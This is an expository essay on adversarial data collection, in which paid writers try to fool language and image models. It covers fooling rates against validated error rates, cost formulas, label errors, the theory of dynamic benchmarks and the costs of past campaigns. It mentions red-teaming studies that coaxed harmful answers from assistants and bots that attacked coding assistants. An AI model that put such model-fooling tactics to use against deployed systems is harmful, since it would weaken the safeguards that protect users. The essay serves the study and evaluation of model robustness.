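# The cost of crowdsourced adversarial data, and cheaper generators built from human attacks

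## How people are paid to find a model's mistakes

Adversarial data collection means getting people to write inputs that a particular machine-learning model gets wrong. The writers usually see the model's answer to each attempt and can try again. Researchers then test models on these examples or retrain the model on them. Most of the work so far deals with language: answering questions about a passage, detecting hate speech, sorting reviews into positive and negative, or judging whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference).

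Researchers turned to this method because they were learning less and less from ordinary test sets. GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018, was supposed to be too hard for the techniques of its day, but systems reached its ceiling within a year. Similar systems still failed on simple questions outside the tests. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of this to accidental regularities in the test data, which make the tests easier than their designers intended. A person who can watch the model answer and then try something else can look for questions where those regularities don't help.

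### One question through the loop

Suppose that a writer, the person whose job is to fool the model, opens a web page and sees this invented passage:

The lighthouse at Harrow Point first shone in 1871. Thomas Reed, its keeper, replaced the oil lamp with an electric one in 1926. His daughter Ellen succeeded him in 1940 and stayed until 1968, when the coastguard installed an automatic light.

The target model, which the writer is trying to fool, answers questions by picking out a stretch of the passage. The writer first asks "Who replaced the oil lamp in 1926?" and highlights "Thomas Reed" as the correct answer. The question is easy because it repeats the passage almost word for word, and the model also returns "Thomas Reed". The second question, "Who kept the light in 1950?", takes a little arithmetic, but the model correctly returns "Ellen". The writer then asks "Whose job did the automatic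 light end?" and highlights "Ellen". The model returns "the coastguard", and the page shows that the writer has won.

The software needs a rule for deciding whether two answers differ. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), whose format the invented item borrows, used a word-overlap score called F1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's words that also appear in the writer's answer, and recall (R) is the share of the writer's words that also appear in the model's answer. If the writer marks "New York" and the model returns "New York City", then P is 2/3, R is 1 and the score is 0.8. Any score above 0.4 counted as a win for the model.

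Other people, called validators, then check the writer's answer, in this case by answering the question independently. Three validators read the lighthouse passage, and all three highlight "Ellen". The item is now a usable example because it fools the target model and passes validation.

Many apparent wins do not get that far. Another writer might ask "Who kept the light during the Second World War?" and mark "Ellen", while the model returns "Thomas Reed". The page shows a win, but Thomas kept the light until 1940, so both answers are defensible and the question is flawed. If it is accepted, the dataset gains a label error, meaning that the answer attached to an example is not the correct one. Whether it is accepted depends largely on the checking rule. Bartolo and colleagues accepted a question if at least one of three validators gave the writer's answer, so a single validator who answered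 "Ellen" would have been enough to keep this one. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, required two people to agree with the writer and brought in a third to break ties.

The loop has changed little since. For *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (May 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues paid people £9 an hour to rewrite true statements so that a lie-detecting classifier would classify them as lies, or lies so that it would classify them as true. Each writer had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. A separate group of 349 people then rated whether the rewrites still fitted the original story, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human attacks, nearly a quarter.

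A research team can stop there, or it can retrain the target model on the new examples and have the writers look for mistakes in the retrained version. Each cycle of collecting and retraining is called a round.

### Two error rates

The fooling rate is the share of attempts on which the target model disagrees with the writer, before anyone checks who is right. The validated model error rate is the share of all attempts on which the model disagrees with the writer and validators confirm the writer's label. For example, if the model disagrees with the writer on 30 of 100 attempts and validators confirm the writer's label on 20 of those 30, the fooling rate is 30 per cent and the validated model error rate is 20 per cent.

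The ten lost attempts may be ambiguous questions, honest slips or cheating. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, and some sent in random pages and insisted that the classifier had erred. This raises the fooling rate but not the validated rate. Honest writers also produce a gap between the two rates. In *Adversarial NLI*, the rate fell from 18.5 to 9.5 per cent after validators checked the examples. A high fooling rate alone is therefore weak evidence about the model, since careless writers can produce it as easily as clever ones.

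The validated rate can also mislead because its denominator may vary. Kiela and colleagues divide validated model errors by all examples, and for natural language inference they report a rate of 33.24 per cent of 170,294 examples. Nearly all of those examples appear to come from *Adversarial NLI*, which has a validated rate of 9.5 per cent, so the two figures are very unlikely to use the same count.

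How often people fool a model also depends on who they are and which passages they attempt. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of linguists and computer scientists won a contest to fool a question-answering model, with a model error rate of 62 per cent before the organisers' validation. The team had tested its tactics beforehand, skipped passages that looked unpromising and often worked in groups, spending five to ten minutes on each passage. The 62 per cent covers 100 hand-picked questions, and it would be a poor guide to how well one hired writer could do with an assigned passage.

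### What the examples are for

Test labels have to be right, because a wrong one penalises models that answer correctly. Training data can be rougher but has to be plentiful, so researchers have concentrated their checking on the smaller evaluation sets. For each target model, Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and had validators answer only the validation and test questions. Nie and colleagues likewise reserved confirmed model errors for their development and test sets, and kept unchecked items in the training data, including items the model had got right.

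A test set can be unfair even if its labels are correct. At *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argued that adversarial data collection suits training and the discovery of failures, but cannot produce a usable fixed benchmark for comparing future models. Writers look for questions that the target model finds hard, so the mix of questions drifts away from the task, and the test penalises systems that resemble the target. The second point is hard to dispute when a test consists only of one model's confirmed errors, because that model scores zero by construction. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models in the loop and testing on all past rounds as well as on ordinary data, which would weaken the objection but not remove it.

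A team testing a safety filter may care about a handful of failures, provided that they are severe and real. Random checking is an impractical way to find them. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those, only one page in 20,000 is a miss. Someone reading pages at random would go through about 20,000 to find one, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Paid searchers look specifically for the misses. The tester cannot use their findings to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the searchers did not pick the examples at random.

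### Filtering and word-swapping

Adversarial filtering is one of two cheaper techniques that are easy to confuse with this one. Researchers run a model over an existing dataset and keep the items it gets wrong. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish this from collection with a model in the loop because a writer in the loop can probe the model and respond to its answers. With the lighthouse passage, filtering would have discarded the first two questions and never produced the third, which the writer thought of only after the first two had failed.

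Automatic attacks alter an existing input by rule. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks add typing errors, which a spell-checker can often catch. Word-level attacks such as TextFooler find the words that most affect the model's prediction and replace them with synonyms, one at a time, until the prediction changes. Sentence-level attacks insert a distracting sentence or paraphrase the whole input.

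Such programs are fast, but they can change a text's meaning. A thesaurus offers "pale" for "light", which would turn a question about a lighthouse into nonsense. The problem is worse with longer texts. When Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, ran an automatic paraphraser on paragraph-long trivia questions, only 3 per cent of its output was valid. That figure reflects the software of 2018, but it is still necessary to check that an altered input means what its label requires.

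### From human to automatic

A generator is a program or model that produces candidate attacks without a person writing each one. Collection methods differ in how much of the work the generator does.

At one end of the range, a person writes everything, as in the lighthouse example. In semi-automatic collection, a generator proposes candidates and people choose, edit or check them. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) built such an assistant for reading comprehension in *Models in the Loop*. The writer highlights an answer, the assistant suggests a question, and the writer accepts, changes or rejects it. At the other end, no person writes or edits. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a language model writes inference items. It is given a sentence and a label, such as "contradiction", and prompted to write a second sentence that has that relation to the first. The new sentence may not fit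 the requested label, so a person or another system still has to check it.

It has become harder to guarantee that crowdsourced text is written by people. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had run crowdsourcing studies with free-text answers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen workers submit text from a language model. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. A project that pays people to write attacks may therefore be paying the same rate for some that a language model wrote.

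Designers can also build a generator from human-written attacks, called seed attacks. They hope to extract attack patterns, which are kinds of change or question that recur across successful attacks. Kovatchev and colleagues give the example of a passage in which the Grand Ole Opry, a country-music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, and the model wrongly returned the Dixie Tabernacle. A program could repeat this trick of asking about a date that nearly matches one in the text on any passage with enough dates.

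### Where the idea came from

*Beat the Machine* (2011) already had much of the modern loop. Its first version paid workers one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong, but they had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then added instant feedback. Workers began looking for easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, so the researchers split the task in two and tied the bonus to how confident the classifier had been in its mistake. In the hate-speech task, the classifier was wrong about 27 per cent of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9 per cent of the pages inspectors checked in a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores.

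*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 workshop contest between builders, who made language systems, and breakers, who tried to defeat them. The organisers asked breakers for minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which a system would get only one right. For example, "I love this movie!" might be paired with "I'm mad for this movie!", because a crude system might read "mad" as a complaint. Breakers saw the systems' output on sample data but had no live feedback. Of the four teams that attacked the sentiment systems, two generated their sentences by machine and had people check them. These teams scored 19.28 and 7.48 on the contest's measure of breaking power, while the two that relied on linguistic knowledge scored 31.17 and 28.66. Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, and the organisers found some of the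 breakers' labels questionable and recommended outside validation in future.

Wallace and colleagues added live feedback and recruited better writers, enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which players interrupt a long question as soon as they know the answer. The interface showed the model's guesses and highlighted the words that had led to them. One writer began a question about Brahms with the name of an archivist, Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model got the answer at once. The writer saw that the name appeared in Brahms's Wikipedia article and described Pohl's post instead, and the model switched to Chopin. Later the phrase "Variations on a Theme" gave the answer away, so the writer translated the title into German. In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. These were harder for machines but not for human players, whose accuracy in a trial was 89.7 per cent on a sample of them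 and 84.2 per cent on standard questions, a difference within the range of chance.

In the same paper, the researchers wrote that human creativity can reveal tactics for automatic methods to copy, and that one could train a model to imitate the writers' edit histories, which the interface had recorded. They did not pursue the suggestion, but later work on generators did.

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues launched Dynabench, an open web platform that researchers could share to run this loop. It hosts target models, shows writers the models' predictions live, sends examples that fool a model to other people for checking, and repeats the process over successive rounds. It opened with tasks in natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. Volunteers could use it directly, and researchers could connect paid workers from Mechanical Turk. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala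 and colleagues, 2022) reduced setting up a new task to writing a short configuration file. This saved engineers' time, but people still had to write and check the examples, and Kiela and colleagues expected the expense to grow each round as the models became harder to fool.

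## Why the price of a usable example rises as models improve

A little arithmetic shows how steeply that expense can rise. Suppose that each attempt costs c, whether or not it works. If the fooling rate is p, a team pays for 1/p attempts, on average, to get one apparent win. If only a share v of the wins pass validation, it needs 1/v wins, and so 1/(pv) attempts, for each usable example. It also buys k validator judgements for every win, at a price of d each. The expected cost of a usable example is therefore:

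c/(pv) + kd/v

The left-hand term is the cost of writing, which is the price of an attempt divided by the validated model error rate, pv. The right-hand term is the cost of checking, where k depends on the checking rule. Under the tie-break rule of Nie and colleagues, k lies between 2 and 3, and a value of 2.3 would mean that the first two validators disagree on 30 per cent of wins.

In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.40, the fooling rate is 30 per cent, 60 per cent of wins pass validation, and each win needs 2.3 judgements at $0.10. Each usable example then costs $2.22 to write (0.40/(0.3 × 0.6)) and a little over $0.38 to check (0.23/0.6), for a total of about $2.61. If the model improves until the fooling rate is 5 per cent and nothing else changes, the checking cost stays the same, but the writing cost rises to $13.33 and the total to about $13.72. Even free validation would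 save only about 38 cents of that.

Real fooling rates can be lower still. In a 2021 study of a writing assistant by Bartolo and colleagues, some people wrote questions without the assistant while trying to beat a strong question-answering model. They took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, about four seconds longer than writers who were not trying to beat a model. But their validated model error rate was only 1.86 per cent. The researchers put the time per usable example at 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes, and almost all of that time went into failed attempts.

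The price of an attempt, c, may change too. Nie and colleagues raised their pay as the rounds got harder, which pushes c up as p falls. They also paid a bonus for each confirmed win, which adds a flat amount to the price of a usable example. They let writers give up on a passage after ten tries (five in the first round). At a fooling rate of 5 per cent, all ten tries would fail on about 60 per cent of passages. The writer would then have to read a new passage, and the formula leaves out the cost of that reading unless c includes it.

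### Why more of the wins are false

Holding v at 60 per cent while the model improved was optimistic, because some wins come from the writer's wrong label rather than the model's mistake, and a good model's answer will usually differ from a wrong label.

Suppose that writers mislabel a share m of their items, that the model disagrees with a share a of those, and that it errs on a share e of the correctly labelled items. False wins then make up this share of all apparent wins:

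ma / (ma + (1 − m)e)

As the model improves, e shrinks but ma does not. The figures in the table below are again invented. They assume that writers mislabel 5 per cent of items and that the model disagrees with 90 per cent of those labels. The last column uses the earlier prices and assumes that validators make no mistakes.

| Model's error rate on correctly labelled items | Fooling rate | False wins as a share of apparent wins | Cost of a usable example |
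|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.0% | 14% | $1.67 |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% | $8.87 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 83% | $43.42 |

Between the last two rows, the model's real errors fall by a factor of five, but the fooling rate falls by less than half because mislabelled items keep it above 4.5 per cent. A team that tracked only the fooling rate would badly underestimate the model's improvement. Real campaigns may show the same pattern, since in *Adversarial NLI* the share of model-fooling examples that passed validation fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 49 per cent in the second.

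Real validators also make mistakes. If they catch 90 per cent of false wins and pass every genuine one, about 2 per cent of the accepted examples have wrong labels when the model errs on 30 per cent of correctly labelled items. The share of wrong labels rises to 9 per cent when the model's error rate is 5 per cent, and to 32 per cent when it is 1 per cent. A checking procedure that was good enough for a weak model can therefore produce a poor dataset with a strong one, even if the writers and validators are just as careful.

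Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this selection effect on photographs. People have rechecked the labels of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard image collection, twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers got wrong. By the newer recheck, 11.1 per cent of all the images were mislabelled. The share was 28 per cent among the images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61 per cent among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11 per cent of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would be looking for. On Guo's figures, roughly a fifth of all the mislabelled images were among the 1,892, compared with under 2 per cent of the correctly labelled ones.

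Cleaner labels do not remove the problem if the models are good enough. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, only 0.8 per cent of the test labels differ from the most common human answer. Guo's strictest screens left between 13 and 36 of these pictures, about half of which were mislabelled.

Nobody composed these images to fool a classifier, so the percentages do not carry over to paid writers, who may mislabel more or less often. Guo did check one collection that people had written as attacks, a set of questions about pictures called AdVQA. Contrary to expectations, annotators disagreed about the answers to only 10.5 per cent of its questions, compared with 19.2 per cent in the ordinary collection VQA v2. Guo's explanation, offered after seeing the result, is plausible: the builders of AdVQA had thrown out questions that annotators judged invalid. ImageNet-A, whose builders had people pick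 out clear images after the screening, also had no more label errors than ImageNet, judging by one annotator's labels for 140 images. Careful checking seems able to undo the selection effect, at a price that rises as v falls.

This changes how a team should divide its money between collecting and checking examples. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a team building a benchmark with unreliable annotators does best to collect one label per item. That is reasonable if errors are random, but in adversarial collection they are concentrated in the items the team keeps, so second and third labels on those items are worth much more.

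Selecting items that models get wrong also favours disputed items that have no single right answer. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove the easy items from four language test sets. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. Most models had scored between 80 and 90 per cent on one of the sets, a large collection of inference problems, but none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest model. With the scores so close together, and not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, the ranking of the models became unstable.

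The same worry applies to *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from academics and other experts. They rejected any question that leading models could answer and put the rest through two stages of human review. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Correcting items whose original question or answer was wrong raised models' accuracy on those items by 30 to 40 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers a separate audit by the company FutureHouse and mentions that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

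It is hard to tell how much of this comes from selection, because very difficult questions are easy to get wrong anyway and neither audit had a comparison group of questions the models had answered correctly. Guo's ImageNet measurements are better evidence for the effect because they include the images the classifiers got right.

### When a generator pays for itself

If a usable example costs $13.72, it may be worth spending a lot on a generator. Let F be the fixed cost of building one, which covers the seed attacks and the work of finding patterns in them. Let h be the cost of a usable example from a person and g the cost of one from the generator. Then n examples cost hn from people and F + gn from the generator, so the generator is cheaper once n exceeds F/(h − g).

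Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team buys 500 seed attacks at $13.72 each, about $6,860, and spends $8,000 on analysis and programming, for a fixed cost of $14,860. The generator produces an attempt for one cent and fools the model 5 per cent of the time, as often as people do. Only 40 per cent of its successful attempts pass validation, because generated text often doesn't fit its label. By the cost formula, a usable example costs $0.50 to generate and about $0.58 to check, or roughly $1.08 in total. The generator breaks even at 1,176 usable examples. Validators account for more than half of its running cost, compared with less than 3 per cent of the price of a human-written example.

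The seed attacks are also usable examples. If the team would have bought them anyway, the generator costs only an extra $8,000 and breaks even after 633 generated examples.

A generated example may be worth less than a human one, for instance because retraining on it corrects fewer errors. If it is worth half as much, the team needs two generated examples, costing $2.15, to replace each human one. With the full fixed cost of $14,860, the break-even point becomes 14,860/(13.72 − 2.15), or 1,285 human examples, which would take about 2,570 generated ones to replace. The number of generated examples more than doubles, but because human examples cost so much more, the number the generator has to replace to break even rises by only 9 per cent.

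A generator saves less money per example when human examples are cheap. At the earlier price of $2.61 per usable human example, and with the generator also fooling the model 30 per cent of the time, it breaks even at about 4,800 examples. If its examples are worth half as much as human ones, it needs to produce about 14,400 of them, enough to replace about 7,200 human examples. A generator is therefore most worthwhile when the model is hard to fool, provided that the generator can still fool it. If people succeed 5 per cent of the time and the generator only 0.1 per cent, each of its usable examples costs about $25.58, and no volume will pay back the investment.

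That condition may well fail after retraining. Bartolo and colleagues noted that fully synthetic questions limit diversity and may not work on other target models or in later rounds. If one round of retraining teaches the model to handle the seed patterns, the team has to buy and analyse new seeds, so it has to break even within each round. A campaign that needed 1,000 generated examples in each of three rounds would never reach the break-even threshold of 1,176, even though it used 3,000 in total.

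### How far repeated rounds can improve a model

The number of rounds worth paying for also depends on how much each one improves the model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt studied this mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022). Their basic setting assumes a fixed distribution of all the cases that matter, a correct label for every case, and that some model of the kind being trained could get them all right. Model builders always find a model whose error rate is at most ε on any data mixture they train on, though they do not find the perfect one. Writers then return a perfectly representative sample of that model's errors. In the simplest version, the next training mixture gives equal weight to the original data and to each batch of errors collected so far. At the end, all the models vote on each case.

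If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each model would get everything in its training mixture right, including every example the earlier models got wrong, so no two models would share a mistake. With three models voting, at least two would be right on every case.

When ε is above zero, the models' mistakes can overlap, but only a little. If the original data already match the cases that matter, the first model errs on at most ε of them. The second model trains on a mixture of half original data and half the first model's errors. Its error rate on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error rate on either half is at most 2ε. In the third round, each source makes up a third of the mixture, so the limit for each is 3ε.

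The majority vote is wrong only when at least two models err on the same case. The first and second both err on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases, the first and third on at most ε × 3ε = 3ε², and the second and third on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε². The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1 per cent, three rounds lower the error bound from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. If ε is 5 per cent, the bound falls only to 2.75 per cent, and if ε is above about 9 per cent, the bound is no better than for the first model alone.

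Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data or the votes, there are cases where the final error stays at or above ε²/8. Their proof uses a sequence of models that all fail on the same small set of inputs, while each also fails on a larger region of its own. Most of the errors that writers find come from the larger regions, so the shared set remains a tiny part of the training mixture, and the next model can get it wrong again without its error exceeding ε. Voting doesn't help, because every model fails on the shared set.

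This worst case rules out a general guarantee of progress beyond that level, but it does not mean every campaign stalls after three rounds. To see whether stalling happens outside the proof, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on inference problems. They used only items that an initial model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to the items each new model got wrong. The vote's average error levelled off above zero on both datasets. The models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote new examples, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how a modern language model would behave.

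Wrong labels make the problem worse. Shirali and colleagues proved that if a share δ of the cases carry random labels, and δ is larger than ε, these cases come to make up a substantial part of the training mixture for a number of rounds that depends on the ratio of δ to ε. With two possible labels, any model is wrong on about half of the randomly labelled cases. If δ is 5 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, those cases add 2.5 percentage points to the first model's error, while genuine mistakes add at most one. Because of the same selection effect, at least 71 per cent of the cases the writers bring back are then noise. Training on them raises the share of noise in the training mixture from 5 per cent to at least 38 per cent after one round.

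Shirali and colleagues proved that a more elaborate design reduces the final error to the order of ε³. It runs the three-round process three times in succession, passing the errors of each combined vote to the next run. This takes nine rounds of human writing, and again there is a limit below which the error can't be guaranteed to fall, in this case ε³/2. They judged that adding further layers might be prohibitive in practice.

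Real writers find some kinds of error much more easily than others and sometimes mislabel them, so the theory is optimistic about writers, which strengthens its negative results. Its assumption of a fixed ε is pessimistic, because ε can fall for reasons unrelated to the collected data. Nie and colleagues, for example, replaced their first target model with a stronger type of model before the second round. With such a change, a campaign can keep improving long after the point where it could stall under the theory, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the writers.

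### Learning, fatigue and diversity

Neither the cost formula nor the theory accounts for writers changing as they work. Someone who discovers that a model mishandles dates will try dates again, so the fooling rate depends on what the writer has already learnt. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues tried to limit this by picking the target at random from several versions of the model at each turn, so that writers could not exploit one version's quirks. They also said that the error rate measures the model only if the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. Both are likely to change over a long campaign.

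Fatigue probably matters most through mislabelling. Suppose that tired writers mislabel 10 per cent of items instead of 5. The share of wins that are false then rises from 14 to 25 per cent against a model that errs on 30 per cent of correctly labelled items, which is tolerable, but from 49 to 67 per cent against a model that errs on only 5 per cent. Writers also have more reason to be tired when the model is strong, and a writer who is paid for wins and has not had one for an hour may start to submit doubtful items.

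The formula also treats every usable example as equally valuable. A writer who finds one good trick can repeat it on a hundred passages, which raises the fooling rate and lowers the calculated price per example, even though the last ninety may teach the model very little. A team that wants variety could instead calculate the price per new attack pattern. That price would probably rise faster than the price per example, because writers tend to find the easiest patterns first.

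## What past collection campaigns cost

That arithmetic used invented prices. Real figures for time, money or yield exist for at least six campaigns, including three already mentioned, *Adversarial NLI*, *Beat the AI* and *Humanity's Last Exam*. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) timed themselves as they tried to fool a question-answering model in the 2022 contest that a team of linguists and computer scientists won. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid people to coax harmful answers out of AI assistants. Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Arena*, describe an Amazon competition in which five university teams built AI coding assistants and five others built bots to attack them.

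| Campaign | Writers | Payment | Volume | Success rate | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial NLI* (Nie and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk workers | Amount unpublished; rose each round | About 169,000 examples | 18.3%, 8.1% and 8.6% in the three rounds | Two other people agree with the writer |
| *Beat the AI* (Bartolo and colleagues) | Screened Mechanical Turk workers | $2 per task of up to five questions; about $27,000 in all | 36,000 questions kept | 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% against three models | Low word overlap between the two answers |
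| 2022 contest (Romero Diaz and colleagues) | Three specialists | None reported | 100 questions | 45% | Same overlap rule |
| Red teaming (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 crowdworkers | Mostly $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations | 38,961 conversations | About 35% | The attacker's own rating |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues) | Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts | $500,000 in prizes | Over 70,000 attempts | About 19% before review, under 4% after | Leading models fail, then people review |
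| *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal and colleagues) | Bots from five teams | $250,000 per team, plus prizes | 19,683 labelled conversations | Unpublished | A code analyser or a majority of three experts |

These rows are too different to rank by price. The 8.1 per cent in the second round of *Adversarial NLI* counts only model errors that validators confirmed, while the 44.0 per cent against the strongest model in *Beat the AI* counts every apparent win. Validators who tried the evaluation questions written against that model found about 83 per cent answerable. If the training questions were equally answerable, about 36 per cent of attempts produced a usable question, which is still more than four times the rate in *Adversarial NLI*.

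Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the checking rules, because Bartolo and colleagues required only one validator in three to give the writer's answer. The tasks also differ, since an inference model picks one of three labels and will sometimes guess correctly, while a model that must find a stretch of text in a passage has many more ways to be wrong. These records don't show how much of the gap is due to skill, pay or the models themselves.

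The records also leave out the researchers' own time, and none gives a price for ordinary data collected from the same people at the same rates. Nie and colleagues conceded that ordinary collection is probably cheaper, but argued that ordinary examples need checking too, and left a detailed comparison to future work. Comparisons within a single campaign are more informative because at least some of the conditions stay the same.

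### The same task against stronger models

*Adversarial NLI* is the best-documented case. The last column below covers only the Wikipedia passages in the third round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the finished dataset | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 20,320 |
| Fooling rate | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
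| Share of apparent errors that survived validation | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per verified example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |
| Median time per verified example | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s | 190 s |

The mean time per verified example rose by 78 per cent from the first round to the second. The second round has two and a half times as many examples, but based on the validated error rates, it produced only about 10 per cent more confirmed errors, roughly 3,800 compared with 3,500.

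The published times probably understate the labour. A validated rate of 8.1 per cent implies about 12 attempts for each confirmed error, but the published mean is 6.4. The mean most likely leaves out some of the work on passages where the writer gave up or the validators rejected the win. At the published pace of about 56 seconds an attempt, 12 attempts would take more than 11 minutes, not six. The same correction raises the first round's figure from 3.3 minutes to 5.3. Neither estimate includes the validators' time.

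In the third round, Nie and colleagues added news, fiction, how-to articles and transcripts of trials and debates to the earlier Wikipedia passages. The validated error rate rose slightly overall but kept falling on the Wikipedia passages, where writers needed more tries than in either earlier round. The mean time per verified example on those passages still fell a little, because each try took about 46 seconds, ten fewer than in the second round. Practice might explain the quicker tries, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

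The cost rose sharply only once, between the first and second rounds. The second round used a stronger type of model, more training data, higher pay and twice as many permitted tries. The figures are consistent with the expectation that better models cost more to fool, but they don't show how much of the increase came from retraining on the writers' own attacks.

The growing share of false wins does not seem to have harmed the evaluation data. An expert read 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3 or 4 per cent as ambiguous or debatable. The two-person check apparently kept working, at least while the validated error rate stayed above 6 per cent.

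*Beat the AI* gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same instructions, pay and source of passages for all three target models, the older BiDAF and the newer BERT and RoBERTa. On ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, their F1 scores were 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 per cent respectively. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the gap to a perfect score shrank by about 72 per cent, but the writers' success rate fell by only about a quarter, from 59.4 to 44.0 per cent. Ordinary test scores would have been a poor guide to how hard these models were to attack.

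Training the workers, writing the questions and validating them cost about $27,000 in total, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions. At $2 for a task of at most five questions, the writing alone must have cost at least $14,400. That leaves up to $12,600 for everything else, including incomplete tasks and work the researchers discarded.

The campaign paid writers $2 per task against every model, but a task took a little over 9 minutes against BiDAF, 12 against BERT and about 11 and a half against RoBERTa. The writers' hourly earnings therefore fell from about $13 to about $10. The payment per task doesn't show the full increase in difficulty because the workers absorbed much of the extra cost of a better model.

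Maintaining quality took further work. Bartolo and colleagues gave each worker a training exercise and read the results themselves. They then checked a sample of each worker's tasks. The sample size grew slowly with the number of tasks completed, so someone who had done 100 tasks had 11 checked. If a worker's success rate in these checks fell below 80 per cent, the researchers removed the worker's qualification and discarded everything that worker had written. They also tried limiting the job to workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" badge. Quality was about the same, but the work came in almost 90 per cent more slowly.

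The questions also became harder for people. The share that validators could answer fell from 88 per cent for BiDAF to 83 per cent for RoBERTa. On the test questions that passed this check, the F1 score of a randomly chosen validator fell from 78.5 to 73.7. Harder questions make validation less reliable when a team needs it most, because a failed check may mean that the question is bad or only that it is hard.

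### What specialists could do

The three contestants in the 2022 contest all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. Working alone, they needed an average of 25 minutes 37 seconds for each question that the platform scored as a win. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each win would cost about $12.80 before validation.

Pairs needed 46 minutes 17 seconds of combined labour per win, or about 23 minutes of elapsed time. Groups of three needed about 74 minutes of labour per win, but that average comes from only five wins. Romero Diaz and colleagues call two people in a session almost as efficient as one, which is true only if the second person's time isn't counted. They also found pair work less tedious, which might justify the extra labour cost on a long campaign.

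In a 2021 study, crowdworkers without a writing assistant needed 81 minutes per usable example against a strong model. The specialists needed 26 minutes, but the two figures are not directly comparable because theirs was measured before validation and the crowdworkers' after it. Results also varied between expert teams facing the same model. The contest's winning team reported an error rate of 62 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the specialists here. The success rate rose with practice, from zero in the first of four solo sessions to 44, 50 and 61 per cent in the next three.

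Some of the time was lost because the scoring rule counted wrong model answers as correct. The platform used the same F1 threshold as *Beat the AI*. One question asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The writers' answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. All four of the model's words appear in the seven-word answer, so precision is 1, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.73, well above the threshold for a model win. In another case the model gave a walkway's closing time as 3:30 pm instead of 6:00 pm, and again most of the words matched.

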